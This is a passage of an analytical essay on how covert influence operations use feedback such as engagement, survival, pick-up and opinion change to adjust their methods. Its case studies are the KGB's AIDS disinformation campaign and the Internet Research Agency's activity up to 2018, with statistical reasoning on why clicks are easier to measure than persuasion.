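# How influence operations learn by trial and error, and what deepfakes have added

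## What an influence operation can learn from its own results

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or events by people who hide who they are or what they want. Governments, political activists and firms that work for hire all run them. Their tools have ranged from forged newspaper stories to networks of fake social media accounts and, more recently, AI-generated video. Operators seldom stop after one attempt. They release something, look at what happened and try again, and over the years their methods change. It is still unclear whether they get better at persuading people or only at spreading material and escaping removal, and whether AI-made media makes their work more effective or mainly cheaper. The answers depend a good deal on how much operators can see of their own results.

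### The vocabulary

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics while concealing who is acting and why. Other definitions are broader. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) counts any effort to influence public debate or decision-making that relies even partly on covert activity. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) does not require secrecy, only a deliberate effort to sway opinion and manipulate decisions. Secrecy matters here because a hidden operator cannot openly ask the audience what it thought.

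Influence operations often spread falsehoods, but they can also use true material. In a 2017 report for the Council of Europe, Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan proposed "information disorder" as the umbrella term for false or harmful information and divided it into three types. Misinformation is false material that people share because they believe it. Disinformation is false material that someone shares to deceive. Malinformation is true material that someone uses to do harm, for instance by leaking private letters. A single operation can mix them. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole genuine emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and offered them to journalists through an invented hacker. A forged story begins as disinformation and becomes misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on.

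The invented hacker was a persona, a fake identity that an operation speaks through. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online, had a persona called Jenna Abrams. A website once ran a short article on the persona's tweet about Kim Kardashian.

Synthetic media means text, images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do, or that presents a person who does not exist as real. When the Internet Research Agency set up a sham news site called PeaceData in 2020, it gave the invented editors computer-generated faces. Those portraits were deepfakes, just as a forged speech by a president would be. A cheapfake is a deception made without AI, such as a misleading cut, a false caption or a forged logo. Doppelganger, a Russian operation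 that copied the websites of European news outlets, relied largely on cheapfakes. The distinction depends only on whether AI was used, so a good cheapfake may well fool more people than a poor deepfake.

### Choose, release, observe, adjust

Trial and error in an influence operation has four steps. Operators choose a message and its format, release it, observe what they can of the results, and then keep, change or drop the approach before starting again.

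Suppose an operator wants voters to turn against a package of military aid. The operator's message is that officials are stealing the money, and the first format is a captioned photograph posted by a persona who claims to be an army nurse. The post does poorly. The operator then puts the same claim in a short video posted by a different persona, and thousands of people share it. The operator can't tell whether the video format made the difference, because the persona also changed, and probably the day and the news around it too. To find out, the operator would have to change only the format. Marketers do this with an A/B test, in which they show two versions of something to similar audiences and compare the results. Vital Strategies' *Using AB Testing for Campaigns on Digital Media*, a guide for public-health campaigners, recommends the method as simple and quick, and includes clicks among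 the measures.

Investigators' standard description of this cycle comes from DISARM, an open catalogue of manipulators' methods and the responses available to defenders. It is modelled on similar catalogues in cybersecurity, and the European Union, the United Nations and NATO have all used it. DISARM divides an operation into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. DISARM Foundation's *Tactic TA12* describes how operators measure effectiveness "for use in planning future events". Operators can also test material before the main release. DISARM Foundation's *Tactic TA08* covers "pump priming", the release of material on a small scale before the general release, and includes a technique called "Trial Content". DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0020* describes this as repeatedly testing how messages perform, for example by A/B testing headlines for engagement or counting how many visitors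 to a website or fundraising page do what the operator wanted.

That entry is weaker evidence than it may look. DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* explains that its compilers included hypothetical methods as well as historical ones, to cover what manipulators might do. As of July 2025, they had recorded no incidents under "Trial Content". Research that relies on the framework has the same gap. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues identified the strategies behind 80 foreign campaigns around elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024, and found that 97.5% seeded a story of their own and 92.5% combined several strategies. They left out the planning and assessment phases because they assumed that every operation goes through them. That may be right, but outsiders who can see an operation's posts can hardly ever see anyone study the results.

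The countermeasures that DISARM pairs with these entries seem meant to attack an operation's feedback. The only one listed for "Trial Content" is a "fake engagement system". For the measurement of effectiveness, DISARM lists a proposal to flood link shorteners, the services that count clicks on a web address, with requests. Both would presumably work by making the operator's figures unreliable.

### Four kinds of feedback

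A feedback signal is anything operators can observe after a release and use to decide what to do next. The four most important signals differ greatly in speed, cost and how closely they measure what operators want to know.

**Engagement** means counted reactions: views, likes, shares, replies and clicks. Operators rely on it because the platform does the counting, starts within minutes, and shows the account holder much of the result for free. Former staff of the Internet Research Agency described an employer obsessed with the number of posts and comments written per day and of likes and retweets received, and leaked files from later Russian contractors contain similar counts. But an angry reply adds as much to the total as a convinced one, and some of the reactions may come from the operation itself. OpenAI found this in a network it nicknamed "Sneer Review". Two of the network's TikTok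 videos had 25,000 likes between them and its main account's tweets drew around 10,000 views each, but the network had written many of the comments itself, with ChatGPT. A manager or client who sees only the totals could not discount those comments, as the staff who posted them could.

**Survival** is whether the accounts, pages and websites are still there the next day, which is easy to check and leaves little room for doubt. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) treats the deliberate use of this signal as a separate stage, called testing platform defences. Some operators post variations of a banned message to see which ones the automatic filters catch. Filters act fast, so operators can learn from them quickly. Operators learn much less from an investigation by a platform's staff, which may take months and end in a takedown, the removal of all the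 accounts together. They then know that something gave them away but have to guess what.

**Pick-up** happens when journalists, celebrities or politicians repeat the material. It is the most visible kind of breakout, which is when content leaves an operation's own accounts and other people begin to spread it. Operators can see pick-up just by reading the news, but it is too rare to learn from easily. Suppose one in 200 of an operator's stories reaches the press, and the operator wants to test whether a new format doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of confirming a doubling, the operator would need to release about 4,700 stories in each format. Nobody is going to do that deliberately, so what operators learn from pick-up is likely to rest on one or two striking successes, in which luck and skill are hard to separate.

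Nimmo's Breakout Scale uses this signal, ranking operations by how far their content has spread. It is meant for investigators who must judge a live operation from outside, without data on anyone's opinions.

| Category | How far the content has travelled | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 against protesters, with 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and silence within a couple of hours |
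| 2 | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that got reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one | The "Pizzagate" and QAnon conspiracy theories, before the press reported them |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation whose false story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
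| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Donald Trump's claim in September 2016 that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| 6 | It brings a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The leaked Democratic emails, after which the party committee's chair and other senior staff resigned |

A category describes an operation at one moment, and an operation's category can fall as well as rise. According to Nimmo, the Internet Research Agency had very little breakout in 2014, reached the top of the scale in late 2016, and had no breakout two years later. Operations seldom stay in Category 3, because a story that spreads on several platforms soon attracts reporters.

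The scale measures potential impact, which can be far from actual impact, as Nimmo's own example of Category 6 shows. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston on the same day, one against an Islamic centre and one in its defence. The invitation to the first encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and an estimated 60 opponents came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered the operation a success, but later concluded that one cannot judge this without knowing what the operators wanted.

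Investigators still use the scale, and most of the grades they give are low. OpenAI put an operation it called "High Five" in Category 2. The operation had posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook, but none of those found drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most drew nothing. OpenAI also found no meaningful breakout in a campaign linked to China that tried to inflame American arguments over data centres. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but misses those that slowly build relationships inside a community, which don't need wide exposure. Its example is a service for hire, exposed by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, whose personas promoted political narratives for paying clients. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares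 the scale with several other methods and notes that they use different words for what they measure, including "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness".

**Change in opinion** is the result operators would most like to measure, but they have almost no way to do so. Nimmo lists four reasons why outside researchers cannot measure it during a live operation. They do not know what the operators wanted. They would need repeated polls before, during and after the campaign, since the comments on a post come only from people who chose to comment. Many other things also move opinion on large subjects such as a war or a presidential candidate. And researchers usually arrive when the operation is well under way. Operators avoid the first and last problems because they know their own aims and start date, but the other two affect them just as much.

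Overcoming those two problems requires an estimate of what people would have thought or done without the operation. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues that influence exists only as a change in behaviour against that counterfactual, and that platform figures are useful only in so far as they help to estimate it. Professional practice follows a similar principle, at least on paper. The US Army's manual on information operations has nine pages on assessing impact, with an emphasis on measurable changes in behaviour. DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques* distinguishes whether the planned actions are taking place from whether the audience's knowledge, attitudes or behaviour are changing, and lists reach and engagement separately as indicators. An operator who reports only engagement has therefore not shown that the operation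 succeeded.

### Learning or selection

The average quality of operators' methods can improve without anybody learning. In a hypothetical group of 100 small networks, half hide their tracks badly and half hide them well. Each year the platforms remove 60% of the careless networks and 20% of the careful ones, and no network changes its methods. After three years, about three careless networks and 26 careful ones remain. The share of careful networks has risen from 50% to 89% only because more of the careless ones were removed, but an observer might conclude that operators had grown more sophisticated.

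This is selection. It differs from deliberate learning, in which the same people see a result and change what they do because of it. The distinction matters for prediction because operators who learn can apply a lesson to a new platform or subject, while a population thinned by takedowns is adapted only to those takedowns. Clients can also cause selection. A government that renews the contracts of firms with impressive reports will, over several rounds, select for skill at writing reports.

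An investigator can tell the two apart only by following a single operator over time or catching it comparing variants. Nimmo and Hutchins recommend the first. Their model divides an operation into ten stages, from acquiring accounts to surviving exposure, so that an investigator can compare an early version with a later one and see what changed. They give several examples of operators changing under pressure. After Twitter removed one of Spamouflage's personas, the operators acquired other existing accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account." When Meta blocked Doppelganger's copied news sites, its operators created hundreds of new web addresses that led to them. Both changes were responses to a signal, so they count as learning, though modest. Spamouflage's operators worked out how to come back, but their posts still drew almost no reaction from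 real people.

How much an operation appears to learn from its own results also depends on where one draws its boundary. Nimmo and Hutchins call an operation new once it has changed most of its methods for acquiring and disguising accounts. By that rule, the people associated with the Internet Research Agency who reappeared in Ghana in 2020 behind a supposed local charity were running a new operation, but they still had whatever they had learnt in the old one. Copying makes an operation's own learning harder to identify, because an operator who imitates surviving operations is learning from other people's results. Investigators can also describe only the operations they detect, so the best-hidden ones are missing from every comparison.

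### Clicks against opinions

The gap between the quickest signal and the most valuable one can be put in numbers. An operator publishes two versions of a post, each seen by 10,000 people. The first draws 100 clicks, a rate of 1.0%, and the second 130, a rate of 1.3%. To judge whether the difference could be luck, a statistician divides it by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (0.013 − 0.010) / √(2 × 0.0115 × 0.9885 / 10,000) ≈ 2.0

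Here 0.0115 is the click rate of both versions together and 0.9885 is the share of viewers who did not click. A z of about 2 means that two equally good versions would differ by this much only about one time in twenty. That is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously, so the operator has just enough evidence to tell the versions apart.

The test can mislead an operator. If two posts get 1,000 views each, and one gets 10 clicks and the other 13, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. This is a reason to doubt Vital Strategies' assurance that even small tests give important feedback. An operator who compares twenty new versions with an old one will, on average, find one that seems to differ even if all of them are equally good. And if the platform's ranking system shows the two posts to different sorts of people, a difference in clicks may come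 partly from the audiences.

Now suppose the operator wants to know whether the post changed anyone's mind. Researchers often measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers on political questions spread widely; a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual measure of that spread, is a reasonable assumption. Say the post moves the people who see it by one point. The operator surveys one group who saw it and one who did not, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is

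n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

where 1.96 sets the one-in-twenty threshold and 0.84 the 80% power. That makes nearly 20,000 completed interviews to assess one post.

That comparison slightly overstates how well the click test performs, because with 10,000 views per version it would detect a real difference of this size only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, as the interview test does, takes about 19,800 views per version. The two tests therefore need similar numbers of people, but they differ in what each person has to do. Views are a by-product of publishing, and the platform logs them whether or not anyone is running a test. For an interview, someone has to find a person, persuade them to answer and usually pay for it, and a covert operator must do all this without revealing who is asking.

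If the operator questions the same people before and after, and their two answers correlate at 0.8, about 3,500 in each group will do. Detecting a shift of half a point rather than a full point takes four times the original sample, about 39,000 in each group. If the operator polls the target population at large and only one person in ten has seen the post, the average shift falls to a tenth of a point and the requirement rises a hundredfold, to roughly 980,000 in each group. Interviewing only people who came across the post naturally does not solve this, because they differ from everyone else in what they read, whom they follow and often what they already thought. The sound method is an experiment that shows the post to people picked at random and withholds it from others, and this needs the full 9,800 in each group.

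With 500 people in each group, a more ordinary size for a survey, the smallest shift the operator could reliably detect would be about 4.4 points. Two messages whose persuasive effects differed by a point or two would look the same. Clicks are far easier to learn from than persuasion, so an operator who works by trial and error can find out fairly soon which headline people open, but may still not know after years of testing which one they believe.

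## From planted newspaper stories to the Internet Research Agency, 1983 to 2018

When the KGB, the Soviet Union's security service, planted a story in a foreign newspaper in the 1980s, about the only result it could see was whether other newspapers repeated it, which could take years. Three decades later, staff at the Internet Research Agency could post in the morning and read the reactions that afternoon. They learned a good deal from this faster feedback about what Americans would click on, but there is little sign that they learned how to change anyone's vote.

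### A letter to the *Patriot*

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a left-wing Delhi newspaper with a circulation of about 35,000, printed an anonymous letter under a headline warning that AIDS might invade India. The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist and anthropologist, claimed that the Pentagon had produced the disease in weapons experiments at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, and was about to move the work to Pakistan.

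In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2009), the historian Thomas Boghardt traced the letter's origins. The KGB had helped to set up the *Patriot* in 1967 as an outlet for its own stories. The letter, supposedly from an anthropologist, quoted an American army research magazine that a KGB officer looking for material in Washington was more likely to read. It also had "virus flu" for "flu virus". Most of its other claims were true. Fort Detrick had developed germ weapons until 1969, and the CIA had tested drugs on people in the 1950s.

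Boghardt calls the letter a dud. No other outlet picked it up, and even the Soviet press ignored it. This was probably because of how the KGB ran its "active measures", the Soviet term for covert or deceptive operations to influence opinion and policy abroad. Officers stationed in foreign capitals read the local press for ideas and sent proposals to Moscow, where a panel discarded most of them and cross-examined the officers who had proposed the rest. Each year, hundreds of the surviving proposals became single pieces that nobody followed up. A few became campaigns, which the Politburo approved and which could draw on the state news agencies, foreign communist parties and front organisations for years. Boghardt suspects that the *Patriot* letter was one of the single pieces. Such pieces were common. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected, counted 5,510 stories planted in India in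 1975 alone. Officers in Moscow therefore did most of the selection before release, using their own judgement. Stories that failed in print left little trace, and nobody had much reason to ask why they had failed.

### The second attempt

The KGB returned to the idea two years later. Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring's *Operation “Denver”*, published by the Wilson Center, includes the earliest document that proves its involvement, a telegram of 7 September 1985 asking Bulgarian intelligence to help convince people abroad, to Moscow's advantage, that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had got out of control. On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran a long article by Valentin Zapevalov making that claim.

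Twenty-seven months after the letter appeared, Zapevalov repeated several of the *Patriot*'s charges almost word for word, according to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987). He did not say that his source was an anonymous letter or give its date, so the revelation looked new. When an American diplomat in Delhi asked the *Patriot*'s editor about the letter, the editor could not recall printing it. The U.S. embassy passed the editor's answer on to newspapers in the region, and the Soviet embassy in Bangladesh then wrote to supply the missing date, July 1983.

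By 1985 circumstances had changed, and AIDS frightened people in many countries. In February of that year the US government had accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive germ weapons programme, which gave Moscow a reason to make a similar accusation. AIDS had also reached the Soviet Union, and blaming Americans may have helped to deflect worry at home. The KGB could have revived the story without studying why the first attempt failed. Its officers seem to have kept a story they liked until events made it useful.

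The KGB also borrowed rumors that were already circulating in the United States. In the MIT Press Reader interview *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, Selvage points out that some gay Americans were already accusing their government of making the virus in 1983. Many Black Americans later found the idea plausible because of the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The KGB added the claim that the virus was made at Fort Detrick. Its propagandists cited American conspiracy theorists, who then began citing texts from the KGB's campaign.

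The foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, had joined the campaign under the codename Denver. Many accounts call the operation "Infektion", but Selvage and Nehring could not find that name anywhere in the files. The campaign had no scientist to support its story until 1986, when Jakob Segal, a retired East Berlin biophysicist, his wife Lilli and the chemist Ronald Dehmlow produced a pamphlet on the origin of AIDS. They argued that army scientists had spliced together a sheep virus called visna and a human leukaemia virus, HTLV-1, in 1977 and tested the result on prisoners, who carried it to New York after their release. Nobody could have spliced the two viruses in 1977, because researchers did not work out the genetic sequence of HTLV-1 until 1983 or of visna until 1985. Researchers had also found antibodies to HIV in African blood taken in the 1950s.

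The pamphlet circulated in Harare, Zimbabwe, at the 1986 summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a meeting of more than 100 mostly poorer countries. It had willing readers there, because many Africans felt accused when Western scientists argued, correctly, that HIV had come from African primates, and Segal used the language of genetics to blame someone else.

Historians disagree about how much the KGB and the Stasi influenced Segal. Boghardt thinks the Stasi passed him material, perhaps through a colleague, without revealing its source. Selvage and Nehring leave open how much the Stasi influenced him, since its foreign arm destroyed about 90% of its files. Geissler and Sprinkle (2019), in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?*, conclude that Segal worked without direction from either service and that the Stasi had trouble keeping track of him. If they are right, the campaign's most valuable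 improvement came from an outsider with his own theory, and the KGB's skill was in noticing him.

### What Moscow could see

The story reached a mass Western audience on 26 October 1986, when the *Sunday Express* in London printed an interview with Segal. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) called this the campaign's big break. The U.S. State Department traced how the story then spread. *The Times* refuted the interview within five days and the *Sunday Telegraph* within two weeks, but a Spanish magazine still quoted it in mid-November. An Argentine daily copied the story from the Spanish magazine on 1 February 1987 and retracted it on 7 February. Around then TASS, the main Soviet news agency, picked up the Argentine version, and a Nigerian newspaper and Sudan's news agency ran the TASS item as news from Buenos Aires. Each copy left out some of the information a sceptical editor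 would have needed, and none included the London papers' refutations.

Soviet-bloc services helped spread the story. TASS had bureaus in 66 developing countries, and many newspapers there could not afford the Western agencies. The State Department counted at least 32 appearances of the story in Soviet media in the first half of 1987. At the end of March, three years and eight months after the *Patriot* letter, Dan Rather reported the Soviet allegation on the CBS evening news without asking the US government for a response.

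In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that their joint effort had spread its version widely. In correspondence quoted by the Russian site Spid.Center, the KGB singled out the *Sunday Express*, which had taken up the story without any prompting and lent it credibility. The KGB was right to value this kind of pick-up, because an unpaid editor's decision to run a story is better evidence than a paid editor's. But the goal in the 1985 telegram was to shape opinion, and in 1987 the KGB was reporting how widely the story had spread.

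Ladislav Bittman, who was deputy head of the Czechoslovak disinformation department in the mid-1960s and defected in 1968, later warned that the services exaggerated what their operations achieved. The people who ran the operations also graded them. According to minulost.cz's *Overview of disinformation and psychological operations of Czechoslovak intelligence*, an internal review of measures approved in 1965 rated six of them highly. The AIDS campaign is a better documented case. Stasi officers told their Bulgarian colleagues that they had secretly helped to pay for a West German documentary featuring the Segals. The film's makers deny it, and in 2017 a German appeal court hearing one filmmaker's defamation suit found Geissler and Sprinkle's sceptical account of the Stasi's role persuasive. After reunification, two former Stasi officers took credit for much of the campaign. Geissler and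 Sprinkle found only three officers, all in one section, who had shown any interest in it, and judged their work late and inept.

In a telephone survey that Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published in 2005, more than a quarter of 500 Black Americans said that a government laboratory had produced AIDS. This figure can't measure the KGB's success, though it is often quoted that way, because the rumour existed in the United States before the campaign took hold there and the memory of Tuskegee would have fed it in any case. Selvage and Nehring suggest that mentions of Fort Detrick are better evidence of Soviet influence, since the campaign popularised that detail. The Fort Detrick claim was among the theories that attracted Thabo Mbeki, the South African president whose government delayed effective HIV treatment, a delay that may have caused 300,000 deaths. Mbeki drew on several theories, though,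 and nobody can say how much this one influenced him.

According to Leonardson's (2020) review of Thomas Rid's history *Active Measures*, Rid considers the AIDS story probably the most successful active measure of the 1980s. In another review, *Playing Ourselves*, pmjuul concluded from the same book that such operations have a highly inflated reputation and only a handful of successes. Both can be true, and the AIDS story is famous partly because the thousands of other planted stories were forgotten.

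### Why the KGB gave way

The Soviet Union ended the campaign because of diplomatic pressure, not because of how readers responded. American ambassadors and press officers wrote to the editors who printed the story and often got retractions, even from a Moroccan communist daily. In April 1987 US officials told a Soviet health delegation that the two countries could not work together on AIDS research while the campaign continued. Soviet doctors wanted that cooperation and had never supported the story. When a reporter asked Viktor Zhdanov, the country's leading AIDS expert, in 1986 whether the United States had made the virus, he replied, "Perhaps it was the Martians." By June 1987 TASS was acknowledging 37 AIDS cases in the Soviet Union, and the health authorities were opening diagnostic laboratories across the country.

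In October US secretary of state George Shultz complained about the campaign to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in person. A week later, two years to the day after Zapevalov's article, two members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Roald Sagdeev and Vitaly Goldansky, wrote in the government newspaper *Izvestia* that they had protested against the accusations and that the academy had played no part in them. McSweegan, in *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS*, reported a meeting of the two countries' academies to discuss joint research, and could not tell whether the reversal reflected Gorbachev's new openness or one faction of the bureaucracy beating another.

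The retreat was incomplete. In 1989 Stasi officers were still trying to interest the Bulgarians in taking over the story, and in 2018 the French service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cited Segal again. Nearly two years of refutation by scientists had not stopped the campaign, but the prospect of losing access to American laboratories, together with a complaint at the highest level, apparently made Moscow retreat.

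### Hoaxes and hot dogs

The Internet Research Agency waited far less time for its results. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin catering contracts, funded the company and said in 2023 that he had founded it. By 2014 it had a department devoted to the United States.

One of the Internet Research Agency's early American efforts was a hoax. On 11 September 2014, residents of St Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages warning of toxic fumes from a local plant owned by Columbian Chemicals. Adrian Chen, who investigated the case for the *New York Times Magazine* in 2015, found dozens of Twitter accounts spreading reports of an explosion. The hoaxers had also prepared a doctored screenshot of CNN's home page, copies of Louisiana news sites and a video in which the Islamic State seemed to claim responsibility. These were all cheapfakes, but they had taken real work to make. Local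 officials could check the story by asking the plant, and the company denied it within hours.

That December some of the same accounts announced an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta, and another group spread a rumour of a fatal police shooting there. A year later, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, company accounts warned of poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys. The national press did not report any of these stories as fact. After 2015 such inventions largely disappear from the record, and the company put its effort into accounts that posed as ordinary Americans with strong opinions. It was already building these personas in 2014, so it ran both methods side by side before letting one lapse. The operators may have learnt that false events are easier to check than opinions, but nobody outside the company has seen a document explaining the change.

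In 2017 the Russian business outlet RBC described a more deliberate experiment. It reported that in the spring of 2015 Internet Research Agency staff advertised free hot dogs at a set place and time in New York, then watched on a public webcam to see whether anyone came. People did, but there were no hot dogs. The account rests on RBC's sources alone. If it is right, this was an unusually clean test, because the operators could see people's behaviour directly and had little reason to think they would have been there anyway. It showed that a post written in St Petersburg could get people to turn up at a place in Manhattan, but not that the same people would come for a political cause, still less change sides.

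The company soon moved on to politics. In his 2019 report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, special counsel Robert Mueller described how the company organized rallies. A persona announced the event and messaged its followers, and staff then recruited one of the Americans who replied to run it in person. Attendance ranged from almost nobody to several hundred, and the two Houston rallies of May 2016 were near the bottom of that range.

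### Marks for every account

Mueller's prosecutors described the company's system of review in their February 2018 indictment, though the case never came to trial. The company recorded how many Americans its posts reached, how many likes, comments and reposts they drew, and how the audience of each page grew or shrank. Managers kept reports on individual pages and posts, and told the staff what mix of text, pictures and video to use. They also checked that accounts sounded American. In September 2016 the company's monthly budget for all its campaigns, in Russia and abroad, exceeded $1.25 million.

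In one of these reviews, in September 2016, a manager criticised the person running "Secured Borders", a Facebook group against immigration, for posting too little against Hillary Clinton and said that it was "imperative to intensify" such criticism. A page that had won its followers by attacking immigrants might well have lost some by posting constantly about Clinton. Staff were therefore under pressure both to post what their audience liked, which improved their figures, and to post the material their managers' client had ordered. Someone who sees only the posts cannot tell which of these pressures shaped any given one.

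The company also took advice from outsiders. In June 2016 a real political activist in Texas told employees posing as Americans that they should concentrate on "purple" states, those that either party could win, and staff began to use the phrase themselves. A year of engagement figures could hardly have taught them this so quickly, because a total count of likes doesn't show which states the likes came from.

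Two teams studied the company's output for the Senate Intelligence Committee, using data from the platforms, and published their results in December 2018. Renée DiResta's team worked for the security firm New Knowledge, and Philip Howard's worked at Oxford University and the analysis firm Graphika. DiResta's team found an Instagram account that started with jokes about Kermit the Frog, moved on to *The Simpsons* and then, in early 2016, became "Army of Jesus", posting Christian images and later political content. The operators changed the subject until one worked, and kept the followers they already had. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing trial and error within a single account.

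The advertisements are the best-known part of the operation and probably the least important. Facebook counted about 3,500 of them, bought for around $100,000, less than a tenth of one month's budget. They served mostly to bring followers to the company's pages. Facebook said in October 2017 that a quarter of them had never been shown to anyone and that half had cost less than $3 each. Facebook charged several dollars for a thousand views, so $3 bought a few hundred, too few to keep chance from outweighing most differences between versions of an advertisement. The operators may have learned something from the advertisements with larger budgets.

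The company's posts, which cost it nothing to publish, reached far more people. DiResta's team counted engagement on each platform:

| Platform | Posts | Engagement | Engagement per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 116,000 | 187 million | about 1,600 |
| Facebook | 61,500 | 77 million | about 1,250 |
| Twitter | 10.4 million, about 6 million of them original | 73 million | about 12 per original post |

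In 2017, as journalists exposed the operation on Facebook and Twitter, the company moved much of its activity to Instagram, which the press was largely ignoring. Howard's team found that Instagram posts rose from about 2,600 a month in 2016 to nearly 6,000 a month in 2017. Facebook posts also rose, from about 2,400 to 4,200, so at first the company was adding a platform more than leaving one. DiResta and colleagues interpret the move as a response to exposure, which would mean the company was learning how to keep operating. But the table shows that Instagram posts also drew more engagement on average, which may have been another motive. Both motives would have favored Instagram, so the timing can't show which one drove the move. DiResta's team also warned that some of the Instagram engagement could have come from click farms, businesses that sell likes, so the platform's advantage may be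 inflated.

Press coverage provided a kind of feedback that no dashboard had offered. When the House Intelligence Committee released examples of the advertisements in November 2017, newspapers and broadcasters around the world reproduced one in which Satan arm-wrestles Jesus over a Clinton victory. Facebook had shown it 71 times before the election, and 14 people had clicked. Seventy-one views would have counted as a failure by any of the company's own measures. Leonardson relates Rid's argument about a similar case, in which the *New York Times* reported on an anti-Clinton advertisement and scores of outlets followed. Rid argued that the coverage produced the effect that the advertisement had not. An AIDS story had needed more than three years to reach American television, but the Satan advertisement got there with no further work by its makers, because they had been caught.

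### Measuring what changed

Facebook told Congress that the Internet Research Agency's posts may have reached an estimated 126 million people between 2015 and 2017, and that they made up about one in 23,000 items in users' news feeds. Neither number measures persuasion, which Mueller did not try to assess. Two groups of political and social scientists have since tried, both by studying Twitter.

In a study published in 2020, Christopher Bail and colleagues twice surveyed 1,239 American Twitter users who identified as Republicans or Democrats, a month apart in late 2017. They used Twitter data to identify who had engaged with the Internet Research Agency's accounts, then compared how those users and the others had changed on six measures, including feelings about the other party and which political accounts they followed. They found no substantial effect on any measure. Those who had engaged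 were mostly heavy users with a strong interest in politics who already followed like-minded people.

This rules out only a large effect over a month. Even if one in ten of those surveyed had engaged with the accounts between the two surveys, the comparison would reliably detect only a shift of about four points or more on a 100-point scale. That assumes a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between answers to the two surveys. Political messages seldom move opinion that much. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on presidential campaign advertisements and reported in 2020 that the average one moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or roughly one point on a 100-point scale. Bail's team could not have reliably detected an effect of that size. The study also began almost a year after the election, and people who had followed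 these accounts since 2015 may have changed their views long before.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the election itself. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during 2016 and collected the posts that would have appeared in each person's Twitter feed, including those from the company's accounts. This is a better measure than engagement, since most people who see a post never react to it. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the company's posts, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of them as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, people saw on average about four of these posts a day, against more than a hundred from national news organisations. The team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or how people voted.

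An operator who follows engagement will tend to reach people who already agree, because they are the ones who like and share the posts. If most of the Internet Research Agency's American audience on Twitter was already sure to vote for Donald Trump, the company had few people there left to persuade, and its own engagement figures would not have revealed the problem.

It also weakens the test, because one per cent of 1,500 is 15 people, too few to estimate the effect of heavy exposure. And because nobody assigned the posts at random, Eady's team had to adjust for differences between people who saw many and people who saw few, and could adjust only for what they had measured. They can fairly rule out a big, general swing caused by these accounts, but no survey of this size could detect a swing as small as 0.6%. A swing that small might have mattered, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania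 and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million, or 0.6%.

Neither team could look at Facebook or Instagram, where the company's posts received nearly four-fifths of their engagement, going by the counts in the table. DiResta's team found that 30 of the company's 81 Facebook pages were aimed at Black Americans. Those pages had about 1.2 million followers, and some of the material urged Black Americans not to vote. Black turnout fell in 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and no study has linked individual Black voters' exposure on Facebook or Instagram to whether they voted.

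## Account removals and how operations changed to survive them, 2018 to 2024

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency had little reason to worry about losing its accounts, because the platforms were hardly looking for them. Over the next two years Facebook and Twitter began to search for covert networks, remove them whole and announce what they had found. In Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020*, Josh Goldstein and Shelby Grossman counted 147 such takedowns between 2018 and 2020. The platforms attributed 47% of the 2018 cases and 76% of the 2020 cases to a specific government, company or group. Operators now had to consider whether a method would get their accounts removed, as well as whether it drew an audience.

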